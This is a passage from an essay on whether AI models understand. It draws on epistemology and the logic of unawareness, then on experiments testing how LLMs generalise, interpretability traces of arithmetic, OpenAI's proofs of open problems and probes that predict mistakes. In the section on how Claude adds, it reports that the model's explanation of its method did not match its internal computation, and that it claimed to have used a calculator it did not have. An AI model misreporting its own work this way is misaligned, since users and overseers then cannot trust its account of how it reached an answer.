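Alison Hills similarly describes understanding as "cognitive control", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). Someone might believe that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but only because a friend said so. To understand why giving is right, Hills thinks, this person must also be able to use the connection between the two ideas, for example by drawing further conclusions from it. The same entry gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never seen because they understand how engines work.

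Jonathan Kvanvig also thinks understanding consists mainly in grasping connections, but he disagrees with Grimm about luck. In one of his examples, a reader picks up an accurate book about how the Comanches came to dominate the southern plains of North America. Most other books on the subject are full of mistakes, and the reader could easily have chosen one of those. Kvanvig says the reader can still understand the subject. Grimm thinks the source of the information matters, and that nobody can gain understanding from an author who made everything up and happened to be right.

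On Grimm's account, someone can therefore meet every condition for understanding without being able to tell that they do. Kvanvig is closer to Zagzebski, since he adds that people do not understand something if their grounds for it are flawed by their own standards. But this only rules out people who have noticed a problem. Neither Grimm nor Kvanvig requires people who understand a subject to know what they have missed.

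Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models reliably pass on information but have no reflective justification for it, which would require access to good reasons for thinking it true. Hila concludes that the models cannot produce reflective knowledge. If Grimm is right that understanding does not require that kind of reflection, it would take a further argument to show that the models cannot understand.

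### Confident mistakes

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, can make the premise more exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) uses the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. The yard may contain a hen that always clucks, a dog that never barks, both, or neither. When Zoe hears clucking, she can rule out the two situations without a hen, but she cannot tell whether there is also a dog.

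In this kind of logic, a person knows a statement p if p is true in every situation consistent with their information. Logicians write this as Kp, and use ¬ for "not". Zoe knows that there is a hen, but does not know that there is a dog.

The principle called negative introspection is that if someone does not know p, they know that they do not know it:

¬Kp → K¬Kp

Zoe satisfies this principle. She lacks information about the dog in both of the situations she considers possible, so she knows that she does not know about it. But Zoe's hearing never misleads her. Suppose instead that Anna is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia, when in fact it is Canberra:

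1. Nobody can know something false, so Anna does not know that Sydney is the capital.
2. If negative introspection held, she would know that she does not know it, and would therefore believe that she does not know it.
3. But Anna is certain that Sydney is the capital, so she believes that she does know it.
4. She would therefore have contradictory beliefs about her own knowledge.

Negative introspection fails unless Anna contradicts herself. Robert Stalnaker gives this argument in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2006). Nearly all epistemologists reject negative introspection, including most of those who think people always know what they know.

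The premise is too strict if it means that nobody understands a subject without knowing all their gaps in it. A historian who is certain of the wrong date for one treaty has a gap she does not know about, but she can still understand the war that the treaty ended.

### Things one has never thought of

Anna can at least consider which city is the capital, but a person may also be ignorant of something because it has never occurred to them. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, distinguishes a lack of information, which is not knowing which of several things happened, from a lack of conception, which is not having thought of one of them at all. Economists call the second unawareness, and it matters to them because people cannot write a contract that covers events they have not foreseen.

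Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of someone who is having a house built and never considers that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. It would be odd to say that he knows he does not know about the regulations. They also mention a doctor in the 1940s who was unaware of AIDS because she had never considered that such a disease might exist. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she could not answer.

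Economists usually represent knowledge with a list of possible states of the world, like the four situations in Zoe's yard. Some had hoped to represent unawareness the same way by giving up negative introspection. Dekel and his co-authors test this idea on a story about Sherlock Holmes's assistant, Watson. If a man breaks in, a dog barks and Watson realises there is a human intruder. If a dog breaks in, a cat howls and Watson realises the intruder is a dog. If nobody breaks in, there is silence, but Watson does not see what it means and still considers all three states possible.

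During the silence, Watson does not know that there is a human intruder. He also does not know that he does not know it because, for all he can tell, he is in the state where he would know. So he seems to be unaware of the possibility. But if unawareness means having no knowledge of something at any level, the model implies that Watson is aware of being unaware of this possibility. That makes no sense, because thinking about his unawareness would mean thinking about the possibility.

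Dekel and colleagues proved that the problem is a general one. They treat an event as the set of states in which it happens, and make three assumptions about unawareness:

- Plausibility: someone who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that they do not know.
- KU introspection: nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular event.
- AU introspection: someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

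Standard models add an assumption called necessitation, that everyone knows whatever is true in every state of the model. The four assumptions together make unawareness impossible. Applied to the man with the driveway, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose he is unaware of the regulations. By AU introspection, he is also unaware that he is unaware of them.
2. Let S be the statement "He does not know that he is unaware of the regulations." By plausibility, he does not know S.
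3. By KU introspection, S is true in every state of the model.
4. By necessitation, he knows S, which contradicts step 2.

He therefore cannot be unaware of the regulations. In symbols, with U(E) for the states in which someone is unaware of an event E, K for knowledge and Ω for the set of all states, the proof is:

U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The sign ⊆ means "is contained in", and ∅ is the empty set, so there is no state in which the person is unaware of E.

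Dropping necessitation does not help much, because most models also assume monotonicity, which means that if one event implies another, anyone who knows the first knows the second. Every event implies Ω, so anyone who knows any event also knows Ω. But steps 1 to 3 show that a person who is unaware of even one event does not know Ω, so that person knows nothing at all.

The authors trace the difficulty to how the models use states. A state describes both how the world might be and what the person thinks it might be like. The man's own picture of the world should leave out the regulations, so that in his picture they are neither in force nor absent. Later models give each person a picture with fewer details. Schipper illustrates one of them with a firm whose shares are worth $100 each. The owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off the share price, and a buyer knows of a possible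 innovation that would add $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility. In the model, the owner can know that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, but nothing in the owner's picture reveals that he is missing the innovation.

Some researchers dispute that standard models rule out unawareness. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, point out that the proof requires the three assumptions to hold in every state, including states included only to describe what someone thinks is possible. In their three-state standard model, the assumptions hold in the state that represents the real situation, and the person is still unaware of something. They also distinguish several meanings of "aware". A detective who ignores a dog's silence has not paid attention to it, while someone who has never heard of computers lacks the concepts to wonder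 about their price. Rathke (2024), in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, proposed a definition of knowledge that allows unawareness within the standard model.

The theorem is about ways of describing knowledge, and does not show which people or machines can notice their gaps. KU introspection is the important part for the premise. If it is right, nobody can list the particular things they have never thought of, so understanding cannot require such a list. People can know in general that such things must exist, but this general knowledge applies equally to every question, so it does not help anyone decide which answers to doubt.

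### A database that marks every gap

A system can mark its gaps without understanding its subject. A simple database, for example, might list pairs of medicines and the effects of taking them together. A pharmacist types in two names, and the database returns either the effect or the words "no record". If every entry is correct, the database never gives a wrong answer and always signals when it has none.

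The database still understands nothing about medicines. It cannot work out what would happen if the patient took half the dose, or whether a new drug that works like an old one would have the same effects. It understands even less than the student in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, who memorises the facts in a textbook and seems to understand very little.

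This is consistent with the argument from gaps, which only needs knowledge of one's gaps to be necessary for understanding. But it matters to users who are impressed when a system admits that it does not know something. A critic could say that the database does not really know it lacks a record, and only produces a fixed message when a search fails. If so, a system can reliably signal a gap without knowing about it, and abstaining at all the right moments would not be enough for a language model to satisfy the premise.

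The database can also mark its gaps easily, because each pair of medicines is either in the list or not. A pharmacologist can reason about drugs that are on nobody's list, and her conclusions become gradually less reliable as the drugs become less familiar. Her knowledge doesn't stop at an exact point, so she will sometimes be wrong about her limits, even though she understands far more than the database does.

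### People who understand and misjudge their limits

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people judge their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the method:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
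3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

In several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding of the items higher before trying to explain them than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have found the illusion in children and experts.

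One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. People may also count what they could easily look up as something they already know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that they may do the same with answers from AI.

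These results count against the premise only if the participants understood something about the items. Many plausibly did. A person who cannot explain how the teeth of a zip lock together may still know that the slider closes it and that a fold of cloth will jam it. That person understands some of what depends on what, even if less deeply than they believe. But a defender of the premise can point out that people overrated themselves on the mechanism, which is the part they did not understand. The drop in ratings also suggests that many people can find a previously unnoticed gap in their understanding when they try to explain something.

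Young children provide a clearer counterexample. Grimm describes experiments by Susan Carey and colleagues in which infants seven to ten months old watched a beanbag fly out from behind a screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, the infants looked longer if nobody was behind it than if somebody was. They seem to have expected someone to have thrown the beanbag. In experiments by Alison Gopnik, children aged two or three worked out which blocks would make a machine play music, and whether a block's shape, colour or size mattered. Grimm also cites evidence that rats and crows can identify causes.

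Infants and animals may be unable to reflect on their own knowledge. If they still understand why some things happen, understanding does not require that ability. Someone could reply that real understanding requires knowledge of mechanisms or general laws. Grimm thinks requiring knowledge of mechanisms is too strict. A cook whose eyes water while she chops onions and carrots understands that the onions are the cause, even if she knows nothing about the chemistry. He responds differently to the demand for laws, arguing that laws provide understanding because they contain information about what depends on what, and that young children and animals can also apply simple generalisations that hold across different situations. The evidence about infants is the weaker part of his argument, because looking longer at something is more direct evidence of surprise than of a grasp of causes. The experiments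 with older children are more convincing, because those children had to choose the right blocks.

Some memory disorders also show that a person can understand one subject while being unaware of gaps in their knowledge of another. People with Korsakoff's syndrome sometimes confabulate, filling gaps in their memory with false accounts that they believe. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks might, when a doctor asks about yesterday, say that he spent it at the office. He is unaware that he has forgotten the day, but he has understood the question and given a relevant reply. The example does not show that he understands his own recent past, so it does not refute the narrower premise that understanding a subject requires knowing what one does not know about that subject.

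The person with Book B, who can add by rote without knowing that it is addition, is a weaker counterexample, because philosophers disagree about whether following the rules amounts to understanding. The children and the cook are more persuasive, because they grasp real connections without needing an accurate picture of what they have missed.

### Knowing where a principle stops

Defenders of the premise can make a better case by starting with the subject matter instead of the person. Every useful principle stops applying somewhere, and part of understanding it is knowing where. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it, but only up to a limit. Suppose a spring stretches one centimetre for each kilogram. A student who correctly predicts five centimetres for five kilograms, but also predicts five metres for 500 kilograms, has misunderstood something about springs,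 because the spring would be pulled out of shape or break long before it stretched that far.

Grimm's account supports this reply, even though he rejects transparency. On his view, someone who understands a subject can say what would happen if things were different, for example if the spring held a different weight. To answer correctly for 500 kilograms, the student must know that the simple rule no longer works.

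Nobody knows all the limits of the principles they use. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because causes have their effects only in combination with many other conditions. Complete understanding would require knowing every variable in a causal system. Heck recommends that scientists treat explanations as provisional and use tools such as formal models to find out where their understanding fails. He does not conclude that they understand nothing.

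The reply therefore works only if understanding comes in degrees. Grimm suggests that how much a person needs to grasp to count as understanding something may depend on the situation. Someone who correctly represents 40 per cent of how the US House of Representatives works might count as understanding it at a cocktail party, but not in an exam. The cook understands a little about onions and tears. If she wrongly predicts that a different kind of onion will have the same effect, her understanding is limited, but she was still right about why her eyes watered.

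Knowing the limits of a principle is different from knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. An engineer may know that springs fail under heavy loads but be confidently wrong about how much a particular spring can hold. A beginner may know nothing about how springs fail, and say so when asked whether the spring can hold 500 kilograms. The engineer understands springs better, but the beginner is safer to consult on this question. Grimm suggests that the ability to reflect on one's reasons belongs to wisdom, because people turn to the wise for advice. This fits the *Apology*, where the craftsmen knew their crafts and lacked only wisdom.

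The premise survives in a narrower form. To understand a subject to a given degree, a system must recognise where the principles it uses stop applying, at least within the range of questions for which we credit it with understanding. A system can meet this condition without having any view about its own knowledge. Critics who use the argument from gaps can therefore no longer conclude that generative models understand nothing merely because they fail to monitor themselves. They would have to show, one subject at a time, that the models apply principles where those principles do not hold. A model that predicts the overloaded spring will stretch five metres understands springs less well than one that predicts it will break, whether or not either model can report what it does not know.

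## Testing whether correct answers carry over to new kinds of question

### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) predicted which questions language models would be unable to answer. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and writing to each other by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A writes. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

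The octopus handles small talk easily. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But B used to write "Cool idea, great job!" when A mentioned nails and ropes, so the octopus sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and begs B for a way to turn them into a weapon. The octopus fails to help because B's old messages contain nothing suitable to copy.

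Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. The octopus has seen only the expressions, and so has a model trained only on text. They conclude that such a model would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". They tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

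Chatbots in 2026 answer questions like this sensibly. Bender and Koller's argument could still hold, because it covers only systems trained purely on text, and many current models also learn from pictures and from people's ratings. Even so, the bear question was a poor test, because whether a question is new depends on what the system has already seen. People have written a great deal about bears, sticks and emergencies, so the question was new to the octopus but not to a model trained on much of the internet.

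### Building a test that pattern-matching should fail

An examiner can keep a model from repeating stored answers by writing the questions after its training ends, leaving some examples out of the training data, or asking questions nobody has answered yet.

The questions should also change a detail that matters to the answer, as in the story of the man who ate his burned steak on the way home. Bender and Koller describe two early tests of this kind on Google's language model BERT. In one, from 2019, Niven and Kao started with a test of reasoning about arguments on which BERT had done surprisingly well. They added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that no telltale word appeared more often with one answer than the other, and BERT's score fell to chance.

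In the same year, McCoy and colleagues studied the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another. BERT tended to answer yes when the two sentences shared many words. That rule fails for a pair like "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". On a set of questions designed so that the rule gives wrong answers, BERT scored well below chance. Guessing would have produced a score near chance, so the lower score shows that BERT was following a wrong rule.

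Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 and other language models on eleven familiar tasks with the rules changed. One task was addition in base nine, where 27 + 62 is 100 rather than 89. They also checked whether the models had grasped the new rule, for example by asking which number comes next when counting in base nine. The models did consistently worse under the new rules, though often far better than if they had only recited the usual answers.

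People are also slower and less accurate in base nine. A lower score shows that practice helps, but it doesn't rule out a general method, because a person who has one may still make more mistakes in an unfamiliar setting. The evidence for pattern-matching is stronger when the wrong answers, such as 89, would have been right under the old rules.

GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024, applied the same idea to school arithmetic. They turned 100 word problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Scores dropped when only the numbers changed. In a harder variant, they added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, and some models' scores fell by as much as 65 per cent. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis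 are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Schoolchildren might do the same, since school problems usually include only the numbers needed, but the study did not test any children. Its models are also out of date. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*, all AI systems struggled with simple word problems only five years earlier, and by October 2026 one was solving research problems by the hundred. The 2024 scores are therefore no guide to a current model's arithmetic. The design is still useful because an examiner can add an irrelevant remark to questions on any subject.

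### Defining a concept and then misusing it

An examiner can also ask a system to use a concept that it has just explained. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that short exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

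Mancoridis and colleagues represent an interpretation of a concept as a function f, which takes a piece of text and returns 1 if the text counts as an example of the concept and 0 if it does not. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S such that any interpretation in F that agrees with f* on all of S agrees with f* on everything. The exam works because F is small. A language model's interpretation might lie outside F, in which case the model could pass the whole exam and still have the concept wrong. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of that name.

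They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology:

1. Each model defined each concept. The researchers marked the 224 definitions and judged 94.2 per cent correct.
2. When a definition was correct, the model had to say whether particular examples fitted the concept. Some were recent competition poems that appeared after the models' training data ended.
3. It also had to produce its own examples under set conditions, and to edit texts so that they did or did not fit.

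The models failed 40 per cent of both the production tasks and the editing tasks. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not. When judging examples, the models were wrong about 28 per cent of the time. The reported failure rate is 0.55 because it is scaled so that 1 means guessing, which gets half of these questions wrong.

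The study's main weakness is that it had no human comparison group. It assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, yet many students can recite the definition of a sunk cost and still misjudge an example. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with a simulation in which a model must also classify several examples correctly before it gets credit for the keystone. Models that met this stricter requirement did only modestly better on later questions. But the simulation counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right, and a system that is right 95 per cent of the time would get all ten right only 60 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues also give examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme example is convincing.

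In another experiment, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later classified what it had written. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a later model trained to reason at length, scored 0.03. This inconsistency is therefore not a fixed property of language models. All the models in the study predate 2026, so judging a newer one would require repeating the test, whose questions are public.

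### Orbits without gravity, and a board game without a board

A model can also predict events accurately without having learned the law behind them. Keyon Vafa, whose example of an AI's map of Manhattan appeared earlier, co-wrote *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). He and his colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, by which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

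Their method, the inductive bias probe, relies on the fact that more than one rule can fit a few examples. Suppose the force on a planet is 1 at distance 1 and 0.25 at distance 2. A straight line through these two points gives –0.5 at distance 3, which would mean that the sun pushes the planet away. Newton's law fits the same two points and gives 0.11. The researchers fit the model to many small sets of examples and check what it predicts for other cases. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to predict what Newton's law does, but this one did not. When the researchers trained it further to predict forces, the formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

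One objection is that predicting an orbit does not require the concept of force. Kepler described the planets' paths decades before Newton explained them, and the model's task required no more than Kepler's description. The probe also measures what a model readily learns next, so it may miss things the model represents but does not use. The result also comes from a model trained only on orbits. A 2026 chatbot has been trained on many textbooks that contain Newton's law and can state it, so asking for the law would prove little. A better test would be to describe an invented universe where the force falls with the cube of the distance and ask the chatbot what the planets do.

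An experiment with the board game Othello produced the opposite result. Players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Beckmann and Queloz recount how Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. The researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still produced legal moves in those games.

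Li compares Othello-GPT to a crow that listens outside a window while two friends call out their Othello moves, and then starts calling legal moves itself. The friends find seeds on its perch laid out like their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position. The researchers did the equivalent with Othello-GPT by finding internal activity that showed the state of each square and changing it as if a disc had flipped. The model then made moves that were legal only on the altered board.

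The crow example is a good reply to the octopus example. Othello-GPT learned from form alone and still built a representation of the board, although the game is far simpler than the island in the octopus example. One likely reason it did better than the orbit model is that it could not predict legal moves well without tracking the discs. Even so, it seemed to rely less on this representation towards the end of a game, possibly because simpler rules of thumb work once few empty squares are left.

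### A network that stopped memorising

Addition gives the clearest example of a network going from storing answers to calculating them. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, and 126 − 113 leaves 13. There are only 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so a network could easily store every answer. They showed it some of the pairs and kept the others for testing.

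Beckmann and Queloz describe how the network soon got every training sum right and nearly all the others wrong, as one would expect if it had stored the answers. Further training seemed to achieve nothing until, after about 10,000 passes through the training sums, the network's score on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this sudden improvement grokking.

The network had learned to add by turning:

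1. It converts each number to an angle. The number 55 becomes 55/113 of a full turn, or about 175 degrees, and 71 becomes about 226 degrees.
2. It combines the two turns with the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. The result is about 401 degrees, which is the same position as 41 degrees.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score, which is highest when turning back by c returns exactly to the start. That happens at 13.
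4. It repeats this on circles that turn at different speeds and adds the scores.

The last step is necessary because on a single slow circle the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well. A faster circle separates them, but it gives high scores to other wrong answers. In symbols, the score for c on a circle that turns k times as fast is cos(2πk(a + b – c)/113). With speeds of 1 and 40, chosen here for illustration, three of the possible answers to 55 + 71 score as follows:

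| Answer | Speed 1 | Speed 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | –0.61 | 0.39 |
| 78 | –0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The network itself used five speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

Nanda and colleagues also disabled parts of the network at different stages of training. Disabling the turning mechanism showed how well the stored answers did alone, and disabling everything else showed how well the mechanism did. The mechanism had begun to form long before the test score rose, so a test given halfway through training would have missed it. The network switched from stored answers to the mechanism because its training penalised large weights, and one compact method needs less weight than thousands of stored sums. Without that penalty, grokking did not occur.

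### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular content, and followed how one feature affects the next. The model works on the sum along several paths at once. One path estimates that the total is near 92. Another uses the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

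This method differs from both a lookup table for whole sums and the method people learn at school. The stored fact about 6 and 9 resembles one entry in the ten-by-ten table of Levesque's Summation Room, but Claude also uses it in situations with no visible sum. The same feature was active when Claude predicted the end of an astronomical measurement that began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes, and when it predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

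When asked how it got 95, however, Claude says it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Claude learned this explanation from the way people explain addition. It learned to do addition separately, through practice at predicting numbers. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, models "learn their own strategies" in training, and their developers cannot easily tell what those strategies are.

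The mismatch between Claude's method and its explanation does not make its sum less reliable, but it means an examiner can't discover a model's method just by asking. The explanation is sometimes accurate, as when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 and the trace matched the steps it wrote down. But for the cosine of 23,423, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation.

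### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use discoveries like these to distinguish three levels of understanding. Like Grimm, they start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections.

Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which one thing can appear. A model from Anthropic had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, in descriptions that did not name it, and in photographs. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and may also track facts that change, as Othello-GPT tracks the state of the board. Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that produces them.

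On this scheme, the network that adds modulo 113 moved from stored facts to principled understanding. That seems right for the sums it can receive, but its understanding is narrow by the standard of the previous section. Someone who understands clock arithmetic can also work out 55 + 71 on a clock with 100 hours, whereas the network was trained only on a 113-hour clock. Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of understanding crystallised, because it is fixed when training ends. Puzzles like ARC-AGI-3 require a different ability, which is finding a new principle on the spot.

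Claude's method of addition is harder to classify because it combines a stored fact, an estimate and a rule about final digits. Beckmann and Queloz think this kind of mixture is typical, and describe a language model as a "motley mix of mechanisms" that work side by side, some principled and some crude. Merullo and colleagues partly separated these mechanisms. When they removed the parts of a model that matter only for particular inputs, the model largely lost its ability to recite texts and answer factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

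A sound reasoning mechanism does not always determine a model's answer. Researchers found a circuit that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the premises are about. Yet models were less likely to accept a valid argument that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions, than an equally valid one about edible fruit. Other mechanisms, which respond to whether a statement is plausible, had outweighed the logical one.

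Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success cannot show which mechanism produced it, and that this weakens the case for trust. Their conclusion holds for success on ordinary questions, where the crude and principled mechanisms produce the same answers. The questions about absurd apples, base nine and undersized kiwis are useful because the two mechanisms produce different answers to them. Tests like these can show which mechanism usually prevails in a particular model, without anyone examining its internals.

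### Questions that nobody had answered

Open problems in mathematics give the strictest protection against leaked answers. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). In October it released papers on 372 open problems. On November 24 it posted solutions to several more, including what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation.

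One of them is about polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polytope is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube, for example, has six faces, three dimensions and a diameter of three. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only about 5 per cent over Hirsch's limit. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions, such as their product or its square, would always be large enough, and this became the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

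OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial bound exists by constructing a family of polytopes whose diameters grow faster than any fixed power of the number of faces, even if each step may cross a low-dimensional face instead of following an edge. The other solution is a method for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under limits such as budgets and capacities. Unlike earlier efficient methods, it takes a number of arithmetic steps that does not depend on how many digits the figures have.

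In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) writes that he organised online collaborations on the Hirsch problem in 2010 and the sunflower conjecture in 2015. Neither group succeeded, but OpenAI settled both problems on the same day.

No lookup table could have contained these answers. The model also could not have copied the verdict on the Hirsch problem from experts, because according to Huiberts most of them would not have bet either way. A guess would have been right half the time, but the model produced a proof, and Lean, a program that checks every logical step, accepted it. The argument from gaps ends with the claim that current generative models will fail on new kinds of question. These results refute that claim if it means that the models will always fail.

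The models may be recombining known techniques, as much human mathematics does. One of the October papers describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. It shows that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread, stay out of a region that nobody had been able to rule out. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said "no one ever imagined" such a result without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. If recombination can solve problems that defeated specialists for decades, calling it pattern-matching is no longer a reason to expect it to fail. Blind search for lucky examples doesn't explain the results well either, since only 78 of the 372 October results were counterexamples.

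The results show much less about how often the model is right. It attempted about 4,000 problems in October, so the 372 in the release are about 9 per cent. The rate on an earlier set of problems was 45 per cent, so it depends heavily on the choice of questions. Failing to solve an open problem is understandable, but it would be very useful to know how often the model produced convincing wrong proofs for the other 3,600, and the release does not give that rate. By October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three of the published proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. Lean had fully checked 42 per cent of the results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some of the rest "could have issues".

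It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to the AI. Only ten of the October results came with the prompts that produced them. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not said how much people steered the work on the Hirsch proof. A proof checker can discard a thousand bad attempts before anyone sees the good one, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a lease or a rash usually gets the first attempt.

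The Hirsch result is correct but can mislead people about the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. Huiberts explains that the result hardly matters in practice, though it seems to mean that the method, usually described as a walk along the edges of a polytope, must sometimes be hopelessly slow. The smallest polytope in the construction has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, and real simplex software uses tricks that the usual description leaves out, including small changes to the limits that provably speed it up. A factory manager who asked the same model whether to replace her planning software would need an answer that took these facts into account, and the model's proof is no evidence that it would give one.

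## Looking inside a model for signs of what it does not know

The factory manager would suffer less harm from a wrong answer about her planning software if the model had an internal sign of uncertainty and that sign affected its answer. The third premise of the argument from gaps is that current models have no such sign. Researchers with access to a model's weights can test this directly by recording and changing the activity inside the model.

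Their results can support three different claims: that a model's internal activity predicts its wrong answers, that this activity makes it decline to answer, and that the activity represents what the model doesn't know. A student might tap her pencil before writing a wrong answer, which helps her teacher predict mistakes even if it has no effect on what she writes. A feeling of doubt that makes her leave the question blank is more useful. Knowing that she has forgotten the date of a treaty is better still, because then she can look it up. Similarly, a model could have internal activity that accompanies wrong answers but never makes it decline, or it could decline without representing what it lacks.

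### Predicting mistakes from internal activity

As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, there are 28 layers and each list has 2,048 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from such a list. The most common kind multiplies each number h by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈ + b

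To build a probe for mistakes, researchers run the model on questions with known answers. They choose the weights and the constant b so that wrong answers get high scores and right answers low ones. They then test the probe on other questions and usually report its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

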